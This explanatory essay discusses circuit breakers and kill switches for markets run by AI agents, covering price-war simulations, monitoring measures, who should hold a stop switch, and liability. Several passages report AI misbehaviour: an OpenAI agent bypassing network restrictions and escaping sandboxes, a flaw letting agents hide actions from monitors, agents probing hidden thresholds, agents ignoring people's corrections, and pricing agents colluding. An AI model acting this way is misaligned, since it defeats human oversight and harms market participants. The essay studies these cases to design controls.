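In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in which agents built on language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). According to the project's poster, the aims include comparing these agents with rule-based ones, finding out what makes them act alike, and testing ways to change their behaviour. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and plans to publish a report.

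The Bank of England told Parliament in April that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee did not think then that firms were using AI agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but warned that this could change quickly.

In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, linked the joint work to trading halts. The central banks are considering whether to introduce "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. A simulation would need a real order book and the exchanges' exact rules to test such halts properly. Some of its agents would also need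 to know about the halts. Wang and Saxena's snapshots did not mention any, so they could not show whether agents would hurry to sell before one.

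## Pausing a marketplace that has no common price

The order freeze and price band Wang and Saxena tested react to the price of a single share. A marketplace where agents hire each other to translate contracts or write programs has no such price. If the average price doubles in an hour, the market may be in trouble, or a few customers may have ordered long translations. The platform therefore needs other ways to detect trouble. It also has to decide what happens to work agents have already started, a problem stock exchanges hardly have.

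### A price war among five firms

A market without an order book can still collapse. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a year in which five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product to 50 customers. Every day, each firm sets a price, buys stock at $1 a unit and pays $2 in overheads. Each customer who arrives compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money closes for good.

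When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those running on OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and GPT's followed a similar pattern. The survivors then charged about three and a half times what the product cost them. None of the firms running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Each figure comes from only three runs, or 15 firms, so the gap between 87% and 67% is only three firms. By the paper's formula, the simulation also takes 5% of each firm's cash every day, so a firm that bought and sold nothing would go bankrupt in about 51 days.

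Karten and colleagues then told some firms never to sell below cost, whatever their competitors did. When each customer looked at only one firm, giving this instruction to three of the five firms kept the bankruptcy rate at 20% or less with every model. When customers compared three firms, the rate with Gemini fell to 7% only when all five firms had the instruction. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even though every firm had the instruction. A platform that helps customers compare prices might therefore make a price war worse.

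Karten and colleagues also trained a small model by rewarding it for keeping the market stable. The trained model held its price near $2, and 68% of the ordinary firms competing with it survived, compared with none before the training.

None of these tests included a pause. A pause alone would probably not have ended the price war, because the firms would have kept paying overheads during it and would have had the same reasons to undercut each other afterwards. The firms sold an identical product, so anyone who knew its cost could have seen that prices were too low. In a market for custom programming, the platform would not know what a job costs the seller, so a price war would be harder to notice.

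### What to watch other than price

A platform without a common price could still count transactions, failures and purchases, or compare what different agents do.

| Measure | What the platform must record | Harmless event that looks the same | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction frequency | The time of every offer and order | Concert tickets go on sale | Slow down to just below the threshold |
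| Failed or disputed deals | The outcome of every deal and every complaint | A popular seller falls behind with its work | File false complaints, or replace a bad seller's account with a new one |
| Concentration of purchases | What each principal buys through all its agents together | A new supplier is simply better than the others | Spread the purchases over many accounts |
| Similarity of agents' actions | What each agent did, and when | Many agents take up a genuine discount | Add random delays, or vary the wording of messages |

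Transaction frequency is the easiest to measure, because the platform does not need to understand what the agents are buying. But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents may negotiate faster and faster as each tries to get its user a better deal. A platform that set its limit at 1,000 offers a minute would then pause more and more often for ordinary business, much as the American exchanges' 350-point threshold had become too tight by October 1997. A threshold set at a multiple of the usual number for that hour and weekday would last longer, though it would also adjust to a fault that grew slowly.

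Failed deals are a more direct measure than prices of what the platform wants to prevent, and they can reveal trouble that doesn't show up in prices. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) simulates agents that buy computing services. In one version of the simulation, prices varied most with 130 agents and less with 140, even though the market with 140 agents was dropping 93% of tasks. To a platform that monitored only prices, the market would have appeared to improve.

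In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a barter market of 18 agents that could take another agent's goods without handing over their own. One set of rules took effect when agents cheated in more than 40% of trades over five rounds, when few trades went through, or when an agent kept targeting the same partner. The penalties rose from warnings to fines and then to a three-round suspension, and they eased after two rounds without cheating.

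A different remedy did best in the simulation, letting agents hand a trade to a neutral program that could carry out both sides or cancel it. The most effective attack on this arrangement reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse. Preventing failures one trade at a time may therefore work better than counting them and punishing the agents responsible. But Ng and Shen's agents traded three standard goods, and a program that can check whether two units of a good have arrived may not be able to check whether a translation is accurate.

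Counting complaints about each seller also works badly if sellers can start again under new names. In a second simulation by Karten and colleagues, one dishonest principal sold used cars through several accounts. Whenever an account's rating fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new account rated 0.8. A market-wide count of complaints would still have risen, but it would not have shown whom to suspend.

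To measure concentration, the platform has to know who is behind each agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. The network had more than 1.5 million agents, but investigators could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. If each agent bought 0.5% of a platform's computing time, a principal with 88 agents would have 44% of it.

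Similarity is the measure most specific to AI agents, since many of them run on the same few models. If 1,000 agents each have a 2% chance of changing supplier in a given hour, about 20 will do so. If 200 do, something other than chance must have led them to act together, but the number does not show whether it was a false rumour or a real discount.

Agents can cause a problem together even when each one reacts sensibly. Reid and colleagues describe an energy market in which one supplier cuts its price slightly and many customers' agents switch to it. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. To detect this pattern, they propose measuring how agents switch between sellers across several marketplaces, which would require rival companies to share data.

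A platform could also let several small alarms trigger a larger one. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a blockchain economy of agents in which software automatically freezes suspicious work, and three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. Ruan and Zhang warn that someone could provoke false alarms to force a halt. A seller that had promised more work than it could deliver might have reason to try. Ruan and Zhang suggest weighting the thresholds by reputation and discounting false alarms, but fake accounts can build up each other's reputations.

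### Fees, rate limits and a full stop

Because each measure can mistake a busy day for a crisis, it makes sense to start with a mild response. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose circuit breakers that work in steps. They have in mind a controlled market, separate from the open internet and from ordinary finance. Software would watch for volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. (The paper's main worry is that many agents together could become far more capable than any one of them, which is why it includes tools.)

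The mildest response is to automatically raise transaction fees or impose rate limits for particular fast agents or one part of the market. The most drastic is to pause all non-essential activity by agents. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the problem, and full operation would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper gives no thresholds, fee levels or time limits, and it acknowledges that many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

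Higher fees discourage agents trying to make money. An agent that sends 1,000 offers to win one $5 job pays $1 if each offer costs a tenth of a cent. At one cent an offer it pays $10, so it has no reason to continue. An ordinary shopper's agent that sends 20 messages at that rate pays only 20 cents. But a faulty agent may ignore the fees and keep sending offers until it reaches its spending cap. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small permanent tax on every interaction, though they concede that it has risks. They tested neither the higher fees nor the tax.

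Rate limits can severely restrict an honest heavy user. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tested two sets of controls in simulated trading, both with a throttle that counted an agent's activity over the previous 30 minutes. A large market maker hit the throttle in every one-hour run. It traded an average of 74 lots under one set of controls and 51 under the other, compared with 301 without controls. The controls included other checks, but a separate comparison showed that the throttle caused most of the drop in volume.

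The market maker could trade again within the hour. In 12-minute runs, it never recovered after hitting the throttle, because the 30-minute window was longer than the run. A shorter window would let both honest and faulty agents return sooner.

As with spending caps, a limit on each agent does not limit what all of them do together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a fleet of agents that share a maximum tolerable loss. With separate checks on each agent, ten agents stayed within the maximum, but 50 agents lost 2.4 times the maximum and 1,000 agents lost 48 times the maximum. A circuit breaker that halted the whole fleet when losses reached the maximum held them to 1.03 times the maximum if it received loss data immediately, and to 2.2 times if the data arrived 50 time steps late.

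The best design in that simulation made each agent reserve part of a shared budget before doing anything it could not undo, and potential losses stayed at about half the maximum however many agents there were. A marketplace could do something similar by limiting the total value of unfinished orders, which doesn't require a common price. But agents would use up the limit as quickly in a genuine rush as in a false one, and each would have a reason to reserve early, just as depositors have a reason to withdraw early when a contract limits withdrawals.

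The last step in these proposals, a pause across a whole marketplace of negotiated services, has not been put into practice. Stock exchanges have long experience of market-wide halts, but their traders can cancel waiting orders during a halt and have little else left unfinished.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect capable agents to learn the thresholds and keep their bursts of activity just below them. They therefore recommend triggers that change and that participants cannot see, whereas stock exchanges publish their thresholds. Reid and colleagues make the same recommendation for limits on shared resources.

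Hidden thresholds might weaken the magnet effect, since nobody would know exactly when to rush. But agents can discover a threshold by testing it. An agent that sends 100 orders a minute, then 200, then 300, until the platform slows it down, has found its limit to within 100 orders a minute. Hidden thresholds also make it hard for customers to tell whether a platform paused because of a fault or because pausing served its own interests. A reasonable compromise would be to publish everything about how a pause works except the figures that trigger it, and let an outside auditor see those.

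### How much a delay helps

Reid and colleagues propose two measures against sudden collective movements in markets where agents from several organisations trade under shared rules. One is to monitor the whole population of agents and impose rate limits or pauses when their actions become too closely correlated. The other is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond. Their report doesn't include a test of either measure.

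A delay is most clearly useful when orders lead to more orders. Suppose agents buy when they see others buying, so that each round has 1.2 times as many orders as the last. If a round takes ten seconds, 100 orders grow to about 23,700 a round after 30 rounds, or five minutes. If the platform delays every order so that a round takes a minute, five minutes contain only five rounds, and the number grows to about 250. Over the five minutes, agents place about 142,000 orders in the faster market and about 1,000 in the slower one, so the delay leaves far fewer trades to undo.

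But the delay has not removed the feedback. Each round still triggers 1.2 times as many orders, so the slower market still reaches 23,700 orders a round, after half an hour instead of five minutes. Someone has to use the extra time to reduce the multiplier. If the platform starts rejecting a quarter of new orders at random after five minutes, the multiplier for accepted orders drops to 0.9 (1.2 × 0.75), and volume falls from 250 orders a round to fewer than 90 over the next ten minutes. Agents that resubmitted every rejected order could undo this.

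A delay that hides information can amplify feedback, although Reid and colleagues expect delays to dampen it as well as slow it down. Suppose an energy supplier offers a cheap tariff and plans to raise the price once 1,000 customers have joined. Agents sign up at a rate of 200 a minute. Without a delay, the supplier raises the price after five minutes. If orders take ten minutes to arrive, the supplier raises the price after 15 minutes, when 3,000 agents have signed up. It must then turn away 2,000 customers or supply them at a price it never meant to offer them. The platform can avoid this by showing suppliers the waiting orders at once and delaying only their effect.

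### What a pause has to settle

If a marketplace pauses at 2 p.m., its agents will be at different stages of many deals. One agent may have offered to translate a contract for $400, an offer that expires at 2:10. If the clock keeps running, the buyer loses the offer without a chance to accept it. If the platform extends the offer, the translator stays committed to the price even though its other work may have changed. The fairest rule is probably to stop the clock and let either side withdraw before trading resumes.

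When a marketplace is paused, an agent may be halfway through a job, such as moving a customer's database to a new server. Stopping it there could leave the database unusable, so the platform might let agents finish work in progress and block only new jobs. But the agent moving the database may be the faulty one, so the platform also needs a way to stop a particular job.

The agent may also have passed part of the work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues say a reliable stop would require tracking everything an agent had delegated elsewhere in the market. Even with that tracking, the stop would not reach agents on other platforms, which would keep working and might expect payment.

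When a pause begins, a buyer's bank may also have approved a payment that has not yet reached the seller. The platform can let the payment go through or hold the money until the pause ends, but it has to tell both agents which it has chosen, because a buyer's agent that gets no answer may pay again. If every payment has its own number, the platform can recognise the second attempt as a duplicate.

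Some purchases can't wait for a pause to end. An agent that keeps a hospital's computers running, for example, may need to buy more computing time. Tomašev and colleagues would pause only non-essential activity, but they do not define "non-essential". If agents could label their own purchases essential, many would. The platform could instead ask principals to register essential purchases in advance, with a low spending cap on each, and check the unusual ones.

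It is also unclear how long a pause should last. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, it could last indefinitely if nobody managed to classify the problem. A marketplace could instead set a short automatic pause, as American stock exchanges do, and extend it only if the platform gives a reason and a new deadline.

Restarting can cause another pause if all the waiting orders arrive together. Suppose a platform normally handles 100 orders a minute and pauses when it receives 500 in a minute. After a 15-minute pause, 1,500 orders are waiting. If the platform releases them all at once, it gets 1,600 orders in the first minute and pauses again. If it releases an extra 100 a minute, it handles 200 a minute and clears the backlog in 15 minutes.

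Unlike a stock exchange, a marketplace of varied services cannot clear its backlog in a reopening auction. It would therefore have to release orders gradually and ask each agent to confirm that it still wants the job done. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe ways to resume activity after an unnecessary interruption but do not describe any. Ng and Shen simulated a rule that eases penalties after two clean rounds, but that rule governs how the market treats cheating, not how the market reopens after a halt.

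## Who should hold the kill switch

Someone must have the power to start and end a pause on an agent marketplace. The platform is the obvious choice, but others can also stop agents. A principal can withdraw its agent's money, a language model's developer can cut off access to the model, and a card network can refuse an agent's payments. With AI agents, people use the term "kill switch" both for a control over one participant and for controls that would stop thousands of agents belonging to different principals at once. These broader switches do much more harm if the wrong party holds them.

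### How the power to stop moves away from the deployer

Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance. At the first, one organisation governs every agent. At the second, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. At the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody governs them all and any common rules are voluntary.

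A company whose purchasing agent buys server hardware can stop all the agents involved if the purchasing agent deals only with the company's other agents and the kill switch reaches every one. But an agent may start other agents to do part of its work, and these can keep running after someone shuts down the first. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down the agents it has started, and that agents have a time limit in case this fails.

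Once the agent buys on a marketplace, the company can still stop its own agent, but not the seller's, and it can't undo a completed deal by itself. Even an order to its own agent may arrive too late. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A kill switch that worked by withdrawing the agent's permissions would fail for the same reason. The marketplace could still block the purchase, because the deal has to pass through its systems.

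On the open internet, the company may not know who runs the other agents. If a fault spread through tools that many agents share, several operators would have to halt together, and Reid and colleagues point out that the operators have no forum for agreeing to do so. Short-lived digital credentials offer a partial substitute. If an agent's credential expires every five minutes, the issuer can stop the agent by not renewing it, at least where others check credentials. But if a fault kept the issuer from renewing credentials for more than five minutes, every agent that depended on it would stop.

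### Seven possible holders

The table compares the candidates. The speeds are rough estimates, and all of them assume that someone has prepared for an emergency.

| Holder | What it can see | Speed | Reason not to stop | Whom it answers to | What else might stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own agent's trades | Seconds if watching, otherwise hours | It may miss a good deal | The sellers it has contracts with | Very little |
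| Company running the agent | All its customers' agents | Seconds to minutes | Lost fees and annoyed customers | Customers and regulators | Its other customers' agents |
| Model developer | Use of its model, but often not the resulting trades | Minutes to days | Lost sales | The companies that pay for the model | Every product that uses the model |
| Payment network | Payments, but not what the principal asked for | Seconds for one card | Lost fees | Banks, merchants and regulators | Payments by people |
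| Platform | All trade on the platform, but none elsewhere | Seconds if automatic | Lost fees, and customers who move to rivals | Its users and sometimes a regulator | Honest agents' trades |
| Public authority | Whatever it can make firms report | Hours or days | Fear of causing a panic | Legislators and courts | Possibly a whole market |
| Elected council | Public records on a blockchain | An hour or more | Members' own investments | The people who elect it | Up to a whole blockchain |

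The principal knows best what the agent was supposed to do, and stopping one agent disturbs few other people. But many principals use an agent so that they don't have to watch. They also need a switch that stops the agent directly, since it may not respond to being told that it is wrong. In the AI Village, a public experiment described by Reid and colleagues, four agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had invented. People repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist, but the agents kept searching until a person ended the search.

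A company that runs agents for many customers can spot a fault that each customer sees only once. But it may have little reason to act if the fault is profitable. Reid and colleagues give the example of pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. They cite a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose by about 36% in areas with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software (not built on language models). The sellers profited at their customers' expense, so they were unlikely to switch the software off.

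A payment network can stop an agent at many shops at once, but it must be able to distinguish people's payments from agents' to avoid blocking both. This is becoming possible. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card's issuer each recognise a purchase by an agent. A network would still have trouble telling an agent's mistake from an unusual request.

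The platform is best placed to hold the kill switch when trouble is confined to one market. It can see both sides of each trade, block both agents and cancel offers that nobody has accepted. But it has conflicts of interest, because it earns money from trading and may run agents that compete with its customers' agents.

A public authority has less detailed information than a platform, but it can make rival companies hand over data. An elected council is less exposed to any single company's interests, but it is usually slow. Arbitrum's council acted days after the KelpDAO theft, whereas Sui's validators froze the Cetus thief's accounts within hours.

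### When a developer stops its own model

A kill switch held by a model developer reaches the most agents, because many agents, including Robinhood's built-in ones, run on the same few models. If agents that share a model all make the same mistake, the developer could stop them without finding out which brokers or platforms they use.

The nearest real case is OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September 2026, which did not involve a market. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

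Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had resumed "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. This suggests that the pause did not affect its customers. If so, OpenAI bore most of the consequences of its own decision, whereas a developer that switched off other people's trading agents would not.

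The episode also shows that a developer may not see everything its agents do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

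A developer who shuts off a model could make many trading agents withdraw at once, which can empty an order book. The shutdown could also leave the agents' existing orders in place with nothing to manage them. Suppose 1,000 trading agents run on one model, and each has a waiting order to buy 100 shares of a small company at $10. The developer shuts off the model but can't cancel the orders, which are already at the exchange. Bad news then lowers the shares' value to $8. The agents can't cancel their orders either, so other traders sell them 100,000 shares at $10, and the agents' principals lose $200,000.

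If the brokers had cancelled the orders when the model stopped, the principals would have avoided this loss. But the order book would have lost bids for 100,000 shares just before people wanted to sell. How far the price fell would then depend on who else was still trading. If the same model also ran many of the sellers' agents, their orders would disappear too, and the price might change less.

The AI Consortium, a group from finance, technology and academia, meets with the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a warning that an outage at an AI provider could cause trouble to spread between firms within minutes. For a bank that relies on the provider's model, a deliberate stop without notice would be much the same as an outage.

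If a developer switched off its model, some agents might switch automatically to another developer's. This would keep them in the market, but it would defeat a stop meant for faulty agents. A developer also can't switch off copies of a model that it has released for anyone to download and run.

A developer could reduce the harm by warning brokers and platforms first, so they could pause trading or cancel the agents' orders in stages. If the agents were breaking into other companies' computers, the developer might have to stop them immediately. For ordinary trading errors, a broker or platform can usually act more precisely, so a developer's switch is better kept in reserve.

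### What the Bank of England is exploring

A switch for an entire market would most naturally belong to a public authority or to exchanges it supervises. Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, raised the possibility of such a switch but did not propose one. She said that trading firms seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. If agents reacted alike, it would no longer be enough for each firm to use its own model well, and someone would also have to be able to observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour.

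Breeden said the Bank's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether markets need a guardrail of this kind, whether they are already resilient enough, or whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. She did not say who would hold a market-wide switch or what would trigger it. But she thought it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes, which makes some way of stopping agents afterwards more important.

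The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members asked whether a kill switch might shut down a faulty system but also impede payments across the financial system. These were members' views, not those of the Bank or the FCA.

The objection is strong because firms often pay their debts with money they expect to receive the same day. Suppose firm A owes B $10 million, B needs that money to pay C $9 million, and C needs B's payment to pay D $8 million. If someone switches off A's payment system, $27 million of payments fail, although only A's system had a fault.

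A narrower switch could prevent A's agents from making new purchases but still let A pay what it already owes. That would not work if the fault were in the payment system itself, so A would then need another way to pay. When discussing cyber attacks in her speech, Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. Either arrangement would also make a kill switch less dangerous to use.

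Some members of the consortium asked whether AI adds risks beyond those of ordinary algorithmic trading, and others replied that AI systems are less predictable and operate at larger scale. If AI does not add such risks, the kill switches that European trading firms must already have may meet much of the need, but they would not cover agents that trade outside regulated markets.

International work is at an early stage. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. A week later, the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further, including those to the financial sector.

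### One holder or several

Giving the switch to several holders can stop trading in more real emergencies or avoid more mistaken halts, depending on how many holders must agree. Suppose a platform gets 100 alarms, ten of them real emergencies. Each holder would stop trading in 80% of the real emergencies and, by mistake, in 10% of the false alarms. If the holders judge independently, the average results are as follows.

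| Arrangement | Real emergencies stopped, out of 10 | False alarms that stop trading, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Two holders, either of whom can stop trading | 9.6 | 17.1 |
| Two holders who must both agree | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Three holders, any two of whom must agree | 9.0 | 2.5 |

With these invented rates, requiring two of three holders to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. But the advantage shrinks if the holders are not independent. Three managers who watch the same faulty data feed will probably make the same mistake. A platform, a payment network and an outside auditor would have different information, though they might take longer to reach each other.

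That delay can be expensive. If the three holders would respond after 5, 20 and 60 minutes, a switch that needs two of them stops trading after 20 minutes instead of 5. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, about $10 million a minute, the extra 15 minutes would cost about $150 million.

A platform can avoid most of the harm from false alarms by letting one holder, or an automatic trigger, start a short pause and requiring a second holder to extend it. A false alarm then stops trading for perhaps 15 minutes. If the second holder doesn't answer and the pause expires, trading would resume even in a real emergency. If the pause instead continues until someone answers, a false alarm could keep the market closed all night.

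OpenAI has chosen to pause when it is unsure whether a serious security alert is real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers certain training runs, tests and uses of the company's most capable models. After an alert about a likely violation of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A training run can usually continue later from a saved copy, but in a market, a customer who misses a sale during a pause may not get another chance.

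OpenAI's timing would also be too slow for a market. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so a fault could continue for about an hour before the rule required staff to stop it. Knight lost most of its money in less time. An agent marketplace would do better to pause automatically and investigate afterwards, at least when a fault could cause large losses within minutes.

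People should still decide when to restart, because an automatic trigger can detect that orders have slowed but not whether someone has fixed the fault. They can restart agents in stages. After an earlier incident in July, OpenAI assessed individual tasks before letting them resume. A platform could likewise begin with agents that do not use the faulty model or tool.

Whoever decides on a restart needs to know beforehand what evidence to look for. An AI Consortium working group suggested that firms identify the type of failure, the signals that reveal it, the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it and the controls that would contain it. A platform could practise this with staged failures, much as Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers with deliberate errors. Drills would also show whether the second holder can be reached at night.

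### Stolen keys and unfair stops

Someone who steals a key that can only stop trading could still profit from the halt. In the earlier example of two platforms that sell computing time, a pause on platform A raised the price on B from $2.00 an hour to $2.60. A thief could buy hours on B at $2.00, use the stolen key to stop A, and sell the hours at $2.60.

As with pauses in blockchain contracts, an automatic expiry would limit how long the thief could keep A closed. The key to restart trading needs stronger protection, because a thief who caused a real emergency could use it to undo the halt. It is therefore reasonable to let one person stop trading briefly but require two to restart it early. Key holders should not trade just before a halt, since they know about it before anyone else.

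Agents might also find a way to interfere with the switch. Asianet Newsable reports that when OpenAI tested its defences during the September pause, agents escaped their restricted environments and moved between systems by exploiting flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws. A company that runs agents should keep its switch on a separate system and test whether the agents can reach it.

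A legitimate holder can also abuse the switch. A shopping platform that sells its own agent could suspend a rival's agents during its busiest week and call this a safety measure. A model developer could do the same to a company whose product competes with its own. Public authorities can be tempted to stop trading because falling prices embarrass them.

Published criteria make such abuse easier to challenge, but a holder can still apply them unevenly. Suppose a platform's own agents and outside agents each have one faulty order in every 1,000, yet the platform suspends 0.5% of its own agents in a month and 5% of the others. An auditor with access to the records would have good reason to ask why. Reid and colleagues recommend shared logs that reveal any later changes, in which each organisation digitally signs the record of what its agents did. Such logs could also record who used the switch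 and on what evidence.

### Liability for stopping and for failing to stop

A holder who may have to pay for a wrong decision will consider that liability before using the switch. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it were sued for halting infrastructure that many agents share. Within a single platform, the terms of use can settle much of this question in advance. The London Metal Exchange won in court partly because its rules gave it the power to cancel trades, while Quoine lost because it had no valid rule for reversing trades.

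Contracts help less when the person who bears the loss has no agreement with the holder of the kill switch. In the example of the 1,000 trading agents, the principals lost $200,000 because the developer stopped its model while their orders were still pending. Their agreements might be only with their brokers, who could reply that they had received no warning.

Liability can also distort the decision to halt trading. Suppose a halt costs a platform's customers $1 million in lost business, whether or not the alarm is real. A real fault would cost them $10 million, all of which a halt would prevent. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of a real fault is above 10%. At 30%, for instance, letting trade continue has an expected cost of $3 million.

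If customers can sue the platform for halting but not for failing to halt, the platform saves money by never halting, even when the chance of a fault is 30%. If they can sue only for failing to halt, it will stop trading at a 1% chance of a fault, costing customers $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. Making the platform pay for both kinds of loss would balance its incentives in theory, but few platforms could afford to insure every trade that a halt might prevent, and customers would find it hard to prove which trades they had missed.

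A more workable rule would protect holders from liability if they follow a published procedure in good faith, but not if they ignore it, fail to test the switch or use it for their own gain. People harmed by an honest mistake would need compensation from another source, such as a fund paid for by trading fees. Regulators could focus on whether the holder was prepared, as the FCA did after the nickel crisis.
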